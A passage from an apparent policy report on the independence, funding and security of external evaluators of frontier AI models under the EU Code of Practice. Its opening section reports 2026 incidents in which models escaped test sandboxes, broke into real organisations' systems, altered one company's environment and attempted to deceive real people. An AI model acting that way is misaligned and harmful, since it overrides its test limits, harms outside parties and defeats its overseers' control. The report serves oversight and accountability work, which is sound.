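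### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the incident is not evidence about outside evaluators. However, it led Anthropic to search its own past tests, and the results of that search are relevant to outside evaluators.

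*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations (three in total). The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks. Anthropic's instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, an error Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither had noticed the error, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

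Other developers had used Irregular's environment too. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had entered a real website during a test that should have been cut off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfigured testing environment and said that Irregular had also reported related incidents at other labs. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026). Irregular replied that this was the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* relays a report by The Information that the model also altered the other company's internal environment.

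At least three developers were thus exposed to a single fault in one evaluator's environment. Anthropic treated the blame as shared, while Meta attributed it to its contractor, an account that placed less blame on Meta. Neither statement settles who should have checked the connection. Under the Code, a provider could not shift all responsibility to the evaluator, because it must ensure that its evaluators are qualified and must secure tests that involve deeper access.

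The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, ran its test on its own systems and deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, including attempts to deceive real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

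AISI attributed the incident partly to its own choices. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough as they improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch tests in real time. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted limits. This only partly explains the incident, since models also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions.

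In both cases, an expert evaluator lost control of its own experiment. Irregular did not know what its test environment allowed, while AISI knew but had not prepared for what a stronger model might do with it. AISI describes this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, but the outsiders involved had not agreed to take part in the tests.

The same mistakes also make the test results less reliable. If a model attacks a real company instead of attempting the intended task, its score is a poor measure of its ability at that task. Faulty instructions can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. A badly configured test is therefore evidence against an evaluator's technical skill as well as its security.

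This need not disqualify an evaluator permanently. AISI's security staff spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Irregular's fault went unnoticed for about three months, until a client searched its records. How an evaluator responds to an incident is a better guide than a clean record, which may only mean that nobody has looked. Such runs can be rare, and Anthropic's six were about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. An assessor should ask whether a candidate has searched its old transcripts for similar cases, and what it changed as a result.

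### What an assessor can ask to see

Certificates are the quickest evidence to check. The best known is for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The assessor should read the certificate's stated scope, because it may cover the office network but not the machines that run the tests. A small team might hold only a basic certificate such as Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that AISI urges organisations to require across their supply chains. The auditors who issue these certificates would not reliably have caught the 2026 errors, because they do not check each test environment before each run.

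To see how an evaluator behaves in practice, an assessor can take the access logs from a past project and compare the people who opened the model with the people the contract named. It is a bad sign if anyone kept access after leaving the team. Under Appendix 4.3, providers should check their own lists of authorised people at least every six months, which is a reasonable interval for an evaluator too.

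The evaluator should show from inside the test environment that the network blocks everything except approved connections, and repeat the check before each set of runs. A network diagram is not enough, because Irregular and its clients wrongly believed that their environment was closed. Anthropic now says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The assessor should also ask who watches the test live and whether that person can stop it.

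The evaluator and the model's developer should agree in writing on which systems the model may access and whether it has internet access, and the model's instructions should match that agreement. OpenAI has said it will review these matters for its outside testing, along with how login credentials are handled, when a test should be stopped and how incidents are reported.

An incident plan should name the people to call and set a deadline for telling the provider. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but, according to OpenAI, informed OpenAI on 3 August. If a tested model has broken into someone's systems, the provider needs to know much sooner, partly because other evaluators may be testing the same model.

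Live monitoring can conflict with the Code's rule that a Signatory may not store or analyse an evaluator's test data without permission. The rule protects the evaluator's questions and methods, and so the integrity of the test, but Anthropic found the incidents in Irregular's environment by reviewing stored transcripts. The evaluator can do the monitoring itself or allow the provider to look only for specified warning signs. If neither monitors the test, the rule may leave a failure undetected.

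### The cost of strict security

Certificates, vetted staff, separate machines and round-the-clock monitoring cost roughly the same whether an evaluator has one client or ten. Large firms can spread that cost across many clients, but a university group with one outstanding specialist in biological risk often cannot. Government institutes may already have cleared staff and secure premises. If providers demanded the highest security for every test, they could lose some of the evaluators best able to find a model's dangerous abilities.

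Having fewer evaluators would not necessarily make tests safer. If most providers rely on the same few firms, one faulty test environment can affect many of them at once, as happened with Irregular. Large organisations do not necessarily run secure tests either, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test that OpenAI ran itself.

It is better to match security requirements to the access an evaluator gets, and to let small teams use the developer's secure systems when they cannot afford their own. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One person could do this because Anthropic supplied the systems. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer controls what evaluators see. When METR and Redwood Research,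 a non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved.

A secure facility shared by several evaluators would reduce that dependence on the host. The Code recognises the benefits of sharing infrastructure for model evaluations, but it offers the AI Office's help to small providers and not to small evaluators.

A provider might also use security demands as a pretext, setting a standard that no critical evaluator can meet, appointing no one, and then relying on the exception for unsuccessful searches. An assessor can test for this by comparing the demands with what the provider asks of other contractors with the same access.

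### When confidentiality silences findings

Evaluators are often in a weak position to negotiate confidentiality terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they work without uniform rules and face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. A provider that drafts the contract can define confidential information so broadly that it includes the evaluation results.

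Under Measure 7.4 of the Code, Signatories include available reports by external evaluators in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A broad enough confidentiality clause could therefore leave the AI Office with only the provider's account of an evaluation. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold the evaluator's report, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep such information confidential. A well-drafted contract lets the evaluator send its full findings to the AI Office.

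Publication is harder, since a report could expose an unreleased product or a weakness the provider has not yet fixed. Charnock and colleagues propose that the provider see the report first and have a narrow right to remove sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the removals affect its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the evaluation. Publishing the terms is especially useful because it shows readers what the evaluator was not allowed to disclose.

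Providers may also argue that findings should stay confidential because they contain hazardous information. An evaluator can usually report that a model gave significant help with a dangerous task without publishing that help. The contract should therefore name someone other than the provider to decide what is too dangerous to publish, since the findings could embarrass the provider.

An evaluator's staff have some protection as whistleblowers, whatever agreements they have signed. The Code does not affect the EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers people who work for contractors. The news agency AP reports that the Commission has also launched a tool for tech workers to report illegal conduct confidentially. These protections cover people who report breaches of the law. A finding that a model is more capable than its provider claimed may not reveal a breach, in which case the contract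 determines who may be told.

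## Ownership, staff and other ties that undermine independence

An evaluator with a fair contract may still soften its findings because it belongs to the provider's corporate group, relies on the provider's help or hopes to work there. The Code addresses such ties in its glossary definition of "independent external", which requires "no financial, operational or management dependence" on the Signatory and freedom from its control over conclusions and recommendations.

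### The definition clause by clause

The word "no" rules out any dependence, but two organisations can do business without either depending on the other. A useful test is whether the evaluator could carry on much as before if the Signatory suddenly ended the relationship, or would have to close or give up its main work.

Ownership is the clearest case of financial dependence, because an owner can sell the firm or shut it down. A large loan or grant can also make an evaluator dependent. It is harder to say whether the evaluation fee counts as financial dependence.

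An evaluator is operationally dependent if it relies on the Signatory for what it needs to do its work, such as staff, computers or data. The drafters cannot have meant to include support for the evaluation itself, because the Code requires Signatories to give evaluators access, information and computing power. Otherwise no evaluator would qualify, since only the provider can supply an unreleased model. Reliance beyond the evaluation could still count. For example, Google and Microsoft are both Signatories and large cloud suppliers, and an evaluator that runs its whole business on one of their clouds might need months to move elsewhere.

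An evaluator has management dependence if the Signatory can direct its leaders, for instance by appointing directors or approving the budget. A Signatory's executive who holds one of nine seats on an evaluator's board cannot dictate decisions, but the evaluator would still struggle to show that it had no management dependence, because that person would help choose its chief executive and set its priorities.

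The bar also covers the Signatory's subsidiaries and "associates", a term the Code does not define. In EU accounting law, a company's associates are firms over which it has significant influence, and the law presumes such influence when the company holds 20% or more of the voting rights. If the same meaning applies here, a Signatory that holds a quarter of the votes in an AI start-up could not appoint an evaluator that depends on the start-up for funding.

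An assessor should look at the Signatory's whole corporate group, although the definition does not mention its parent company. On a narrow reading, a provider that belongs to a large technology group could appoint a testing firm owned by the group's parent. That reading is hard to defend, because the Code's provisions serve the assessment of systemic risk and the parent could give orders to both companies.

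The clause on control covers pressure that does not depend on money or management. For example, if a provider prescribes the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous, its choices largely determine the evaluator's conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not merely validate approaches the company has already selected.

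The evaluator must be free from control "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so both are compulsory. An evaluator that lacks either fails the definition even if nobody has put pressure on it. This is the easiest part of the definition to check because the safeguards and policies are documented. The definition does not specify whose policies are meant. The evaluator needs one, but a Signatory could usefully adopt one too, for example to stop its recruiters from approaching evaluators during a test.

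### Shares, jobs, investors and access

The definition applies to the evaluator as "a natural or legal person". An evaluator that is an organisation is judged on its own dependence, and the private interests of its staff are addressed mainly through the conflict-of-interest policy.

Shares are the easiest private interest to measure. Suppose a test leader holds €500,000 of shares in the provider from an earlier job there. If a bad result delays a release and cuts the share price by 5%, reporting it costs her €25,000. A colleague whose pension fund holds a small stake in the same company has no comparable motive to hide the result. A sensible policy would bar direct holdings for anyone who designs, runs or signs off the test, but allow holdings through broad investment funds.

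The wording is in the present tense, so it mostly doesn't cover past employment. Someone who left the provider last month may no longer depend on it, yet she might now be testing safeguards she helped build. But many people learn to evaluate advanced models at AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) calls technical experience at a provider a potential "genuine asset" for an evaluator.

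The influence of possible future employment is harder to detect. A signed job offer from the Signatory would create financial dependence, but the hope of one leaves no record and can influence a whole team if the Signatory regularly hires from that team. An assessor can ask how many of the evaluator's former staff now work for the Signatory. Two out of forty would mean little, but ten would suggest that people treat the evaluator as a route into the Signatory.

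An investor can connect two companies that have no direct dealings. Suppose a fund owns 40% of a testing firm and a much more valuable stake in the provider. A damaging report would cost the fund more than it could earn from the testing firm. The fund is neither the Signatory nor, in most cases, its subsidiary or associate, so the first half of the definition does not cover the tie. The second half covers it only if the Signatory exercises control through the fund. The same problem arises with a charitable foundation that pays for evaluations out of an endowment invested in AI companies. The assessor should find out who can remove the evaluator's directors, and whether those people would gain from a reassuring result.

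A team that advised a provider on its safeguards and then tests them is reviewing its own work. This is a conflict of interest even if the advice brought in only 2% of the team's income and so created no financial dependence. Audit law bans some combinations of this kind outright. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, also restricts experts who have such roles. According to the Future of Life Institute, its restrictions cover consultancy and strategic advice even without a contract or payment, including lectures that companies organise and seats on their scientific advisory boards. Unpaid membership of an AI company's safety council would be closely equivalent to such a seat.

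An evaluator can depend on a company for access even if the company doesn't pay it. Many evaluators do research between commissions and want early versions of models and free computing credits for that work. The Code guarantees adequate access only to evaluators that a Signatory has appointed, and the Signatory decides whether to appoint them again. A group that relies on early access to one company's models for its publications is operationally dependent on that company under any reasonable reading. A group with similar access to four companies' models is less exposed, since it could lose access to one and continue its research.

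Evaluators may also depend on a provider's models as tools. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If such an agent runs on the provider's own model, part of the evaluator's judgement comes from the provider. A model closely related to the one being evaluated might also overlook the same faults. The evaluator can reduce this risk by having people, or another developer's model, check a random sample of the agent's work.

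### An evaluator tied to a rival

The definition concerns whether an evaluator depends on the Signatory or is controlled by it. A testing firm owned by a rival AI developer could therefore meet every clause. The rival would benefit from an exaggerated warning that delayed the Signatory's release, and from whatever the firm's staff learned about the model. Two developers could also test each other's models while remaining formally independent, and each would have a reason to be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment.

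The Code may not exclude evaluators owned by a Signatory's competitor. It requires "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies, and a policy that ignored competitors would arguably be unsuitable. However, the definition presents these policies as a means of staying free from the Signatory's control, which a competitor's ownership does not threaten. A Signatory would normally avoid a competitor's testing firm to protect its own secrets, but it has less reason to do so if it expects a favourable result. The same wording also leaves out political interests, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

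The AI Act is stricter about the experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. Under Article 68(2), they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Article 92(2) applies that requirement when the Commission appoints them. In its call for the July workshop, the Commission instead cited Article 92(3), which concerns access to models.

Copying "any provider" into the Code would close the gap, but a strict reading that counted every past contract as a tie would exclude the most experienced evaluators, who have worked for several developers. METR, for example, has carried out assessments inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A better rule would exclude evaluators that any AI developer owns or governs, and require the rest to disclose ordinary evaluation contracts with other developers.

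### The rules for experts the Commission appoints

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on its evaluations and enforcement proceedings. In assessing independence from any provider, the draft required it to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, as well as contracts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, is dated 20 July, five days after the workshop on evaluators under the Code. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

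The final regulation keeps the list of factors. The Commission must consider contracts with "the provider concerned or any other provider" over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. The regulation gives no reason for this, but an expert who earns a living from repeat appointments might come to depend on the Commission. None of these factors disqualifies anyone automatically, because the Commission only has to take them into account.

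Three further provisions go beyond the Code's definition. Every appointed expert must make a declaration of interest. The Commission may end an appointment if circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. The provider may also submit reasoned objections to an expert. An objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails to meet the criteria. The Code gives nobody a similar right to object to the evaluator that a provider chooses.

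In April, the Future of Life Institute criticised the draft for lacking a duty to declare conflicts and asked for a rule on ending appointments. The final text contains both, although the institute wanted the Commission to be required to dismiss an expert whose independence was compromised. The institute also said the draft overlooked ties other than contracts, such as research funding, computing access, advisory boards and dependence between institutions. The term "resources" in the final text might implicitly cover some of these.

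The Commission may select experts through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) specified that they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms and may not delegate their work. It grouped members who no longer meet the independence requirements with those who resign. Personal appointment makes an expert's ties easier to trace than those of a firm, whose staff and owners can change during a project.

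The regulation does not address where the Commission's evaluators may work afterwards, but it has a rule for providers' advisers. A provider facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file. If one of them takes a job with that provider, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or within three years of its end, the adviser and the provider must promptly tell the Commission. The rule is mainly meant to protect confidential documents. A similar duty to report new jobs would suit evaluators under the Code and would restrict their careers much less than a ban.

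| Rule or proposal | Whose ties count | Past ties | Declaration of interests | Later jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Code's definition | The Signatory, its subsidiaries and associates | No set period | No express duty | No rule |
| Experts the Commission appoints | Any provider | Contracts over at least the previous 12 months | Compulsory | No rule |
| Future of Life Institute's proposal for those experts | Any provider of general-purpose models | From August 2028, a conflict in the previous 12 months excludes the expert; for the two years before that, only ties to the provider under test count | Compulsory, public and covering three years | 12-month ban |
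| AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators | Frontier AI companies | No set period | Duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | No rule |

These periods are short by the standards of other EU agencies. The Future of Life Institute notes that the European Medicines Agency looks back three years at employment in the pharmaceutical industry, while the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. The institute accepts that AI, as a smaller and newer field, cannot yet adopt such long periods. Until 2 August 2028, it would let people move straight from a provider into an evaluator's role without any restriction based on past ties. That goes too far in one respect, because a researcher could leave a company and immediately start testing safeguards she had worked on there. A rule against evaluating one's own earlier work would prevent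 this and shrink the pool of evaluators very little.

### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the basis for the others. Before it signs, the evaluator lists the relevant ties of the organisation, its owners and the people on the project, and it updates the list if anything changes. The Future of Life Institute would include the current interests of close family members, which intrudes on the privacy of people who have no part in the work. Disclosure does not remove a conflict, and it helps only if someone reads the list and can act on it. A provider that likes the evaluator has little reason to act on an awkward declaration. Sending the declaration to the AI Office with the Model Report would give it a more critical reader.

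Recusal means that a person with a tie stays out of the evaluation concerned. It suits ties held by individual staff, and the organisation can still use their skills for other clients. Small teams lose a large share of their capacity this way. If two of an organisation's five specialists used to work for the provider, recusal removes 40% of its capacity for that job. Recusal does not work when the owner or director has the tie, because that person can still influence everyone who remains.

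Selling the shares removes the financial interest completely. But shares in a private AI company may be hard to sell, and a former employee may face a large tax bill or have to accept a low price. Someone who hands the shares to a trustee still gains when their value rises. Anyone who cannot sell should stay out of evaluations of that company, and preferably of its closest rivals.

Cooling-off periods restrict moves between providers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want them both before an evaluation, to address loyalty to a former employer, and afterwards, to reduce the temptation to please a future one. Charnock and colleagues would extend the later period to cover jobs at the developer's competitors, but acknowledge that such rules limit careers and could make recruitment harder. Evaluators' staff may earn less than their counterparts at AI companies, so a long ban could drive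 away the people with the most options. The provider could take on part of the burden by promising not to recruit anyone from the evaluation team for a year.

Under rotation, an evaluator replaces the staff who work on a provider's models after a certain time. This counters familiarity, in which evaluators gradually come to share the assumptions of the people they regularly deal with. However, the new staff have to learn the provider's systems, and the evaluator needs at least two teams competent in the same risk. Few organisations have two teams that can test for loss of control. If rotation is impossible, Charnock et al. suggest that other staff at the evaluator, who have no contact with the developer, periodically review the findings.

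A contractual right to report unaltered conclusions costs little money and directly limits the provider's control. The provider may remove sensitive details and correct factual errors, but it may not rewrite a finding or delay it indefinitely. The right is worth little if the provider can end the contract as soon as it sees a bad interim result, so the contract should restrict early termination and entitle the evaluator to report on work done before any termination. Charnock and colleagues also propose a "safe harbour", a promise that evaluators will not face legal liability for testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process. Without one, a cautious evaluator might test only what its lawyers consider safe.

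None of these terms helps if the evaluator wants to please the provider, so ownership and governance ties should lead to exclusion, while most individual ties should lead to disclosure and recusal. Charnock and colleagues similarly consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with earlier connections to an AI developer, because so few people have the expertise. Two of them, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were vice-chairs in the drafting of the Code. Their later views make it less likely that the drafters intended "no dependence" to exclude everyone who once worked at an AI company, though this does not settle what the Code means.

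### AEF-1 and the AI Office's proposal

Evaluators have begun to write their own standard terms. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's invitation to the network's public launch, promised a new standard for independent evaluations, presumably AEF-1. In its September letter, the Forum says that Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risk, were early adopters of AEF-1.

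AEF-1 defines terms for evaluations, which apply only where a provider and an evaluator both accept them. Its early adopters are evaluators, who have an interest in strong rights for themselves. This does not justify dismissing the terms, because a provider drafting alone would have the opposite bias. But an evaluator's adoption of AEF-1 does not bind the company that hired it, so an assessor should still read the contract.

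The letter shows what the Forum regards as the minimum for evaluators who work inside companies. Frontier AI companies must not own or govern the evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and no reward may depend on their findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and can speak directly to the company's board. The company must not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and they need funding that would continue after such conclusions.

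The Forum's conditions refer to AI companies in general, so they also exclude a testing firm owned by a rival AI company, which makes them stricter than the Code on ownership. They are weaker on staff because they do not mention past or future employment. The word "significant" leaves room for argument about whether consultancy and cloud contracts count.

The AI Office's planned scoring system also covers independence. In its summary of the workshop report, the European Commission wants evaluators to be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". "Influence" is broader than the Code's "dependence". A single board seat, or a consultancy contract worth 2% of income, could create influence without dependence. The AI Office may have been paraphrasing loosely, and it cannot amend the Code through a workshop report, but a provider should prepare for questions about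 such ties. The summary still refers to "the provider", so it does not cover ties to the provider's rivals.

The Commission mentions suggested criteria for financial and management independence but none for operational independence. Operational independence may be the hardest of the three to score, because every evaluator relies on the provider for access to the model.

Scoring also fits the definition awkwardly, because the Code allows no dependence and an evaluator that a provider owns does not count as partly independent. A score can help to compare evaluators that all meet the definition, for instance by favouring one with four clients over one with two. As with expertise, a high total should not make up for a failure on ownership, governance or control, so these need a separate pass-or-fail check.

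### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the hardest to fit to the definition, because they work much like employees, often at a desk in the provider's offices. METR carried out its first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised an outside team ongoing access, with company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed his company to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

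The better view is that working on site does not by itself destroy an evaluator's independence. The Code requires providers to give evaluators the access they need, and for some questions only on-site access is adequate. The European Commission also treats embedded evaluators as external to the provider in its call for the January 2027 workshop. Still, someone who works on the provider's laptop, in its building and with its permission is arguably operationally dependent on it. The other safeguards matter more for embedded evaluators, since the provider controls their daily working conditions.

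The two assessments so far were too short to show much about the effects of long stays. METR's assessment at Anthropic took three weeks. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to further visits to resolve open questions. The extra time improved the investigation, but OpenAI could have refused it. An evaluator who needs the host's consent to continue has a reason to stay on good terms with it, so the contract should give the evaluator a right to request more time and access, and require the provider to explain any refusal.

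Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence because companies change their internal systems so quickly that findings can soon be out of date. They accept that long-term proximity could threaten independence, and draw on other industries for remedies. In the United States, for example, the nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. However, these inspectors work for a public authority that the plant did not choose and cannot dismiss, whereas embedded AI evaluators have so far been present at the invitation of the company they assess.

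Working on the provider's equipment can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues list managed devices and activity logs among the possible security measures. These protect the provider's secrets, but they could also show the provider which lines of inquiry the evaluator is following before it has reached a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues also warn that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine its independence. One solution would be for the provider's security staff to hold the logs, open them only after a specified warning sign, and keep them from the teams under review.

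An embedded assessment does not automatically fulfil the duty in Appendix 3.5, either. That duty covers evaluations of the model for each systemic risk, whereas METR's work at Anthropic tested the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. A provider could host an evaluation team for months and still need another evaluator to test whether the model helps with biological weapons.

In its call, the European Commission mentions cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators as additional safeguards that embedded work may require. It also asks what evaluators may publish about access a provider refused, and how to resolve disputes over widening an assessment already under way. The last question bears directly on the Code's definition, because a provider that makes the final decision on what evaluators may examine can keep them from evidence for an unwelcome conclusion without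 changing their report.

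## Who pays the evaluator

An outside evaluation costs money for staff, computing time and secure premises, and the Code does not specify who must pay. The Signatory is the obvious payer because the Code makes it responsible for having the evaluation done. But the glossary bars any "financial dependence" on the Signatory, so a provider has to decide whether an ordinary fee creates such dependence before it can sign a contract.

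### What "financial dependence" could mean

On the strictest reading, any payment from the Signatory disqualifies an evaluator. This reading relies on the word "no" before "dependence" and on the lack of a minimum amount. The AI Office's broader word, "influence", also supports this reading, since a modest fee can influence an evaluator that does not depend on it.

However, the support that Signatories must give evaluators under the Code, such as computing power and free access, is worth money. If every benefit created dependence, a Signatory would break one provision by obeying another. "Dependence" is also narrower than "payment" or "financial relationship", which the drafters could have used instead. A ban on fees would leave only evaluators funded by donations or public budgets. Many Signatories would then find no evaluator to appoint and could use the exception for unsuccessful searches,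 so external evaluation would no longer be the default.

The most permissive reading, which allows payment of any size as long as the evaluator's conclusions stay free, makes the ban on dependence redundant, because the definition also requires freedom from control. The reading has some support in the text, since the definition ends with conclusions and recommendations, and the "contractual safeguards" it requires imply that the two sides have a contract. But it would let an evaluator that got 80% of its income from one Signatory pass if its contract were good enough, although no contract term protects it from losing the Signatory's next job.

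The best reading lies between these two and treats a fee as compatible with independence unless the evaluator needs it too much. This keeps the ordinary meaning of "dependence" and gives effect to both halves of the definition. Its weakness is that the Code sets no limit on that need. The drafters wrote figures where they wanted them, such as 20 business days for a typical evaluation, so we can't read a fixed percentage into the definition. A client's share of the evaluator's income and the size of the evaluator's reserves are both evidence of whether it is dependent.

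The AI Office also seems to accept that payment alone does not disqualify an evaluator. The scoring that the European Commission describes covers financial independence, and there would be little to score if any payment ruled an evaluator out.

### How evaluators are funded now

METR comes closest to meeting the strictest reading. It says on its website that it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control.

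That last rule is stricter than METR's earlier one. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. Under the old rule, staff of the companies METR assessed could in principle have supplied nearly half of its budget, even if the companies themselves paid nothing.

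METR's income has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a group of donors gave about $38 million to a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison is inexact because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

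METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant" without putting a value on it. It uses this access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says that this benefit and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Accenture, a large consulting firm, is at the other end of the range. Anthropic pays it directly to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, at Anthropic. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. That other business matters more here than the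 size of the evaluation fee, because Accenture could put it at risk by publishing a damaging report.

Other evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million round in August 2026. It had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Irregular, whose test environment was involved in the incidents of 2026, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. Venture capital lets a young firm turn down clients for a few years, but investors expect the firm to grow, and its most obvious customers are AI developers.

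CNBC reports that developers are seeking support from small groups including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. It adds that evaluators mostly operate as nonprofits. A nonprofit can charge fees just as a company can, so its status doesn't show who pays it. A provider that wants to appoint Apollo, or any other nonprofit, should ask who its largest payers are and what share of its funding each provides.

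Many engagements involve no fee. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish evaluations that a developer merely allows from those it commissions and pays for. They see a conflict of interest in paid work, but note that the developer controls the terms in both cases. In a disclosure described by NPR, SecureBio said it had been promised five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release and ended up with four. The AEF-1 standard says that evaluators often need at least 20, but a different payer would not have given SecureBio more time.

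### What share of income is too much

Suppose an evaluator has total resources of €4.0 million a year, counting free model credits at list price. A provider pays it €0.5 million to test one model, which is 12.5% of the total. A start-up in which the provider holds a quarter of the votes also gives it €0.2 million of credits for the evaluator's own research. If the start-up counts as the provider's associate, the credits are added to the payment, and the provider's share rises to 17.5%.

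*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, discusses thresholds of 10% and 15%. The fee alone is above 10% but below 15%, while the fee and credits together are above both. An assessor who overlooked the credits would wrongly conclude that the total was below 15%.

EU law on financial audits also uses 15%, but it calculates the share differently. The rule covers audits of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client provides more than 15% of all the auditor's fees in each of three consecutive years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee, which oversees the accounts, and discuss the threat to the auditor's independence. The committee then considers whether a second auditor should review the work before the report comes out. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two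 more years.

One year at 17.5% would therefore have no consequences under the audit rule, and the credits would not count because they are not fees. But the rule measures the share against fee income alone. If €2.5 million of the evaluator's resources were donations and €0.2 million were credits, its fee income would be only €1.3 million.

| Calculation | Provider's share | Above 10%? | Above 15%? |
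| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee as a share of all resources | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| Fee and associate's credits as a share of all resources | 17.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Fee as a share of fee income | 38.5% | Yes | Yes |

Total resources are the better basis under the Code, because donations would keep the evaluator running if the client left. Donations restricted to a particular project should not count, since they could not cover the salaries that the fee had paid. The numerator should leave out credits that the evaluator uses up in testing the provider's model, because they are part of the support the Code requires and the evaluator gains nothing from them after the test. It should include credits for the evaluator's own research, which are a benefit the evaluator could lose.

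Reserves can matter as much as the percentage. If the evaluator in the example has €2.0 million in the bank, it could replace the lost fee for four years. With no reserves, it would have to cut an eighth of its spending almost at once. The fee may also pay for one team. Suppose it covers the full €0.5 million a year that four biologists cost. The organisation could do without the client, but the biologists, who write the findings, would expect to lose their jobs if the client left.

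Thresholds also work badly in a market with few buyers, and the drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least ten clients to keep each one at or below 10% of its income, and at least seven under a 15% limit. Hardly any specialist could manage that, so a strict limit would in practice require evaluators to have donors, public contracts or customers outside the group of providers.

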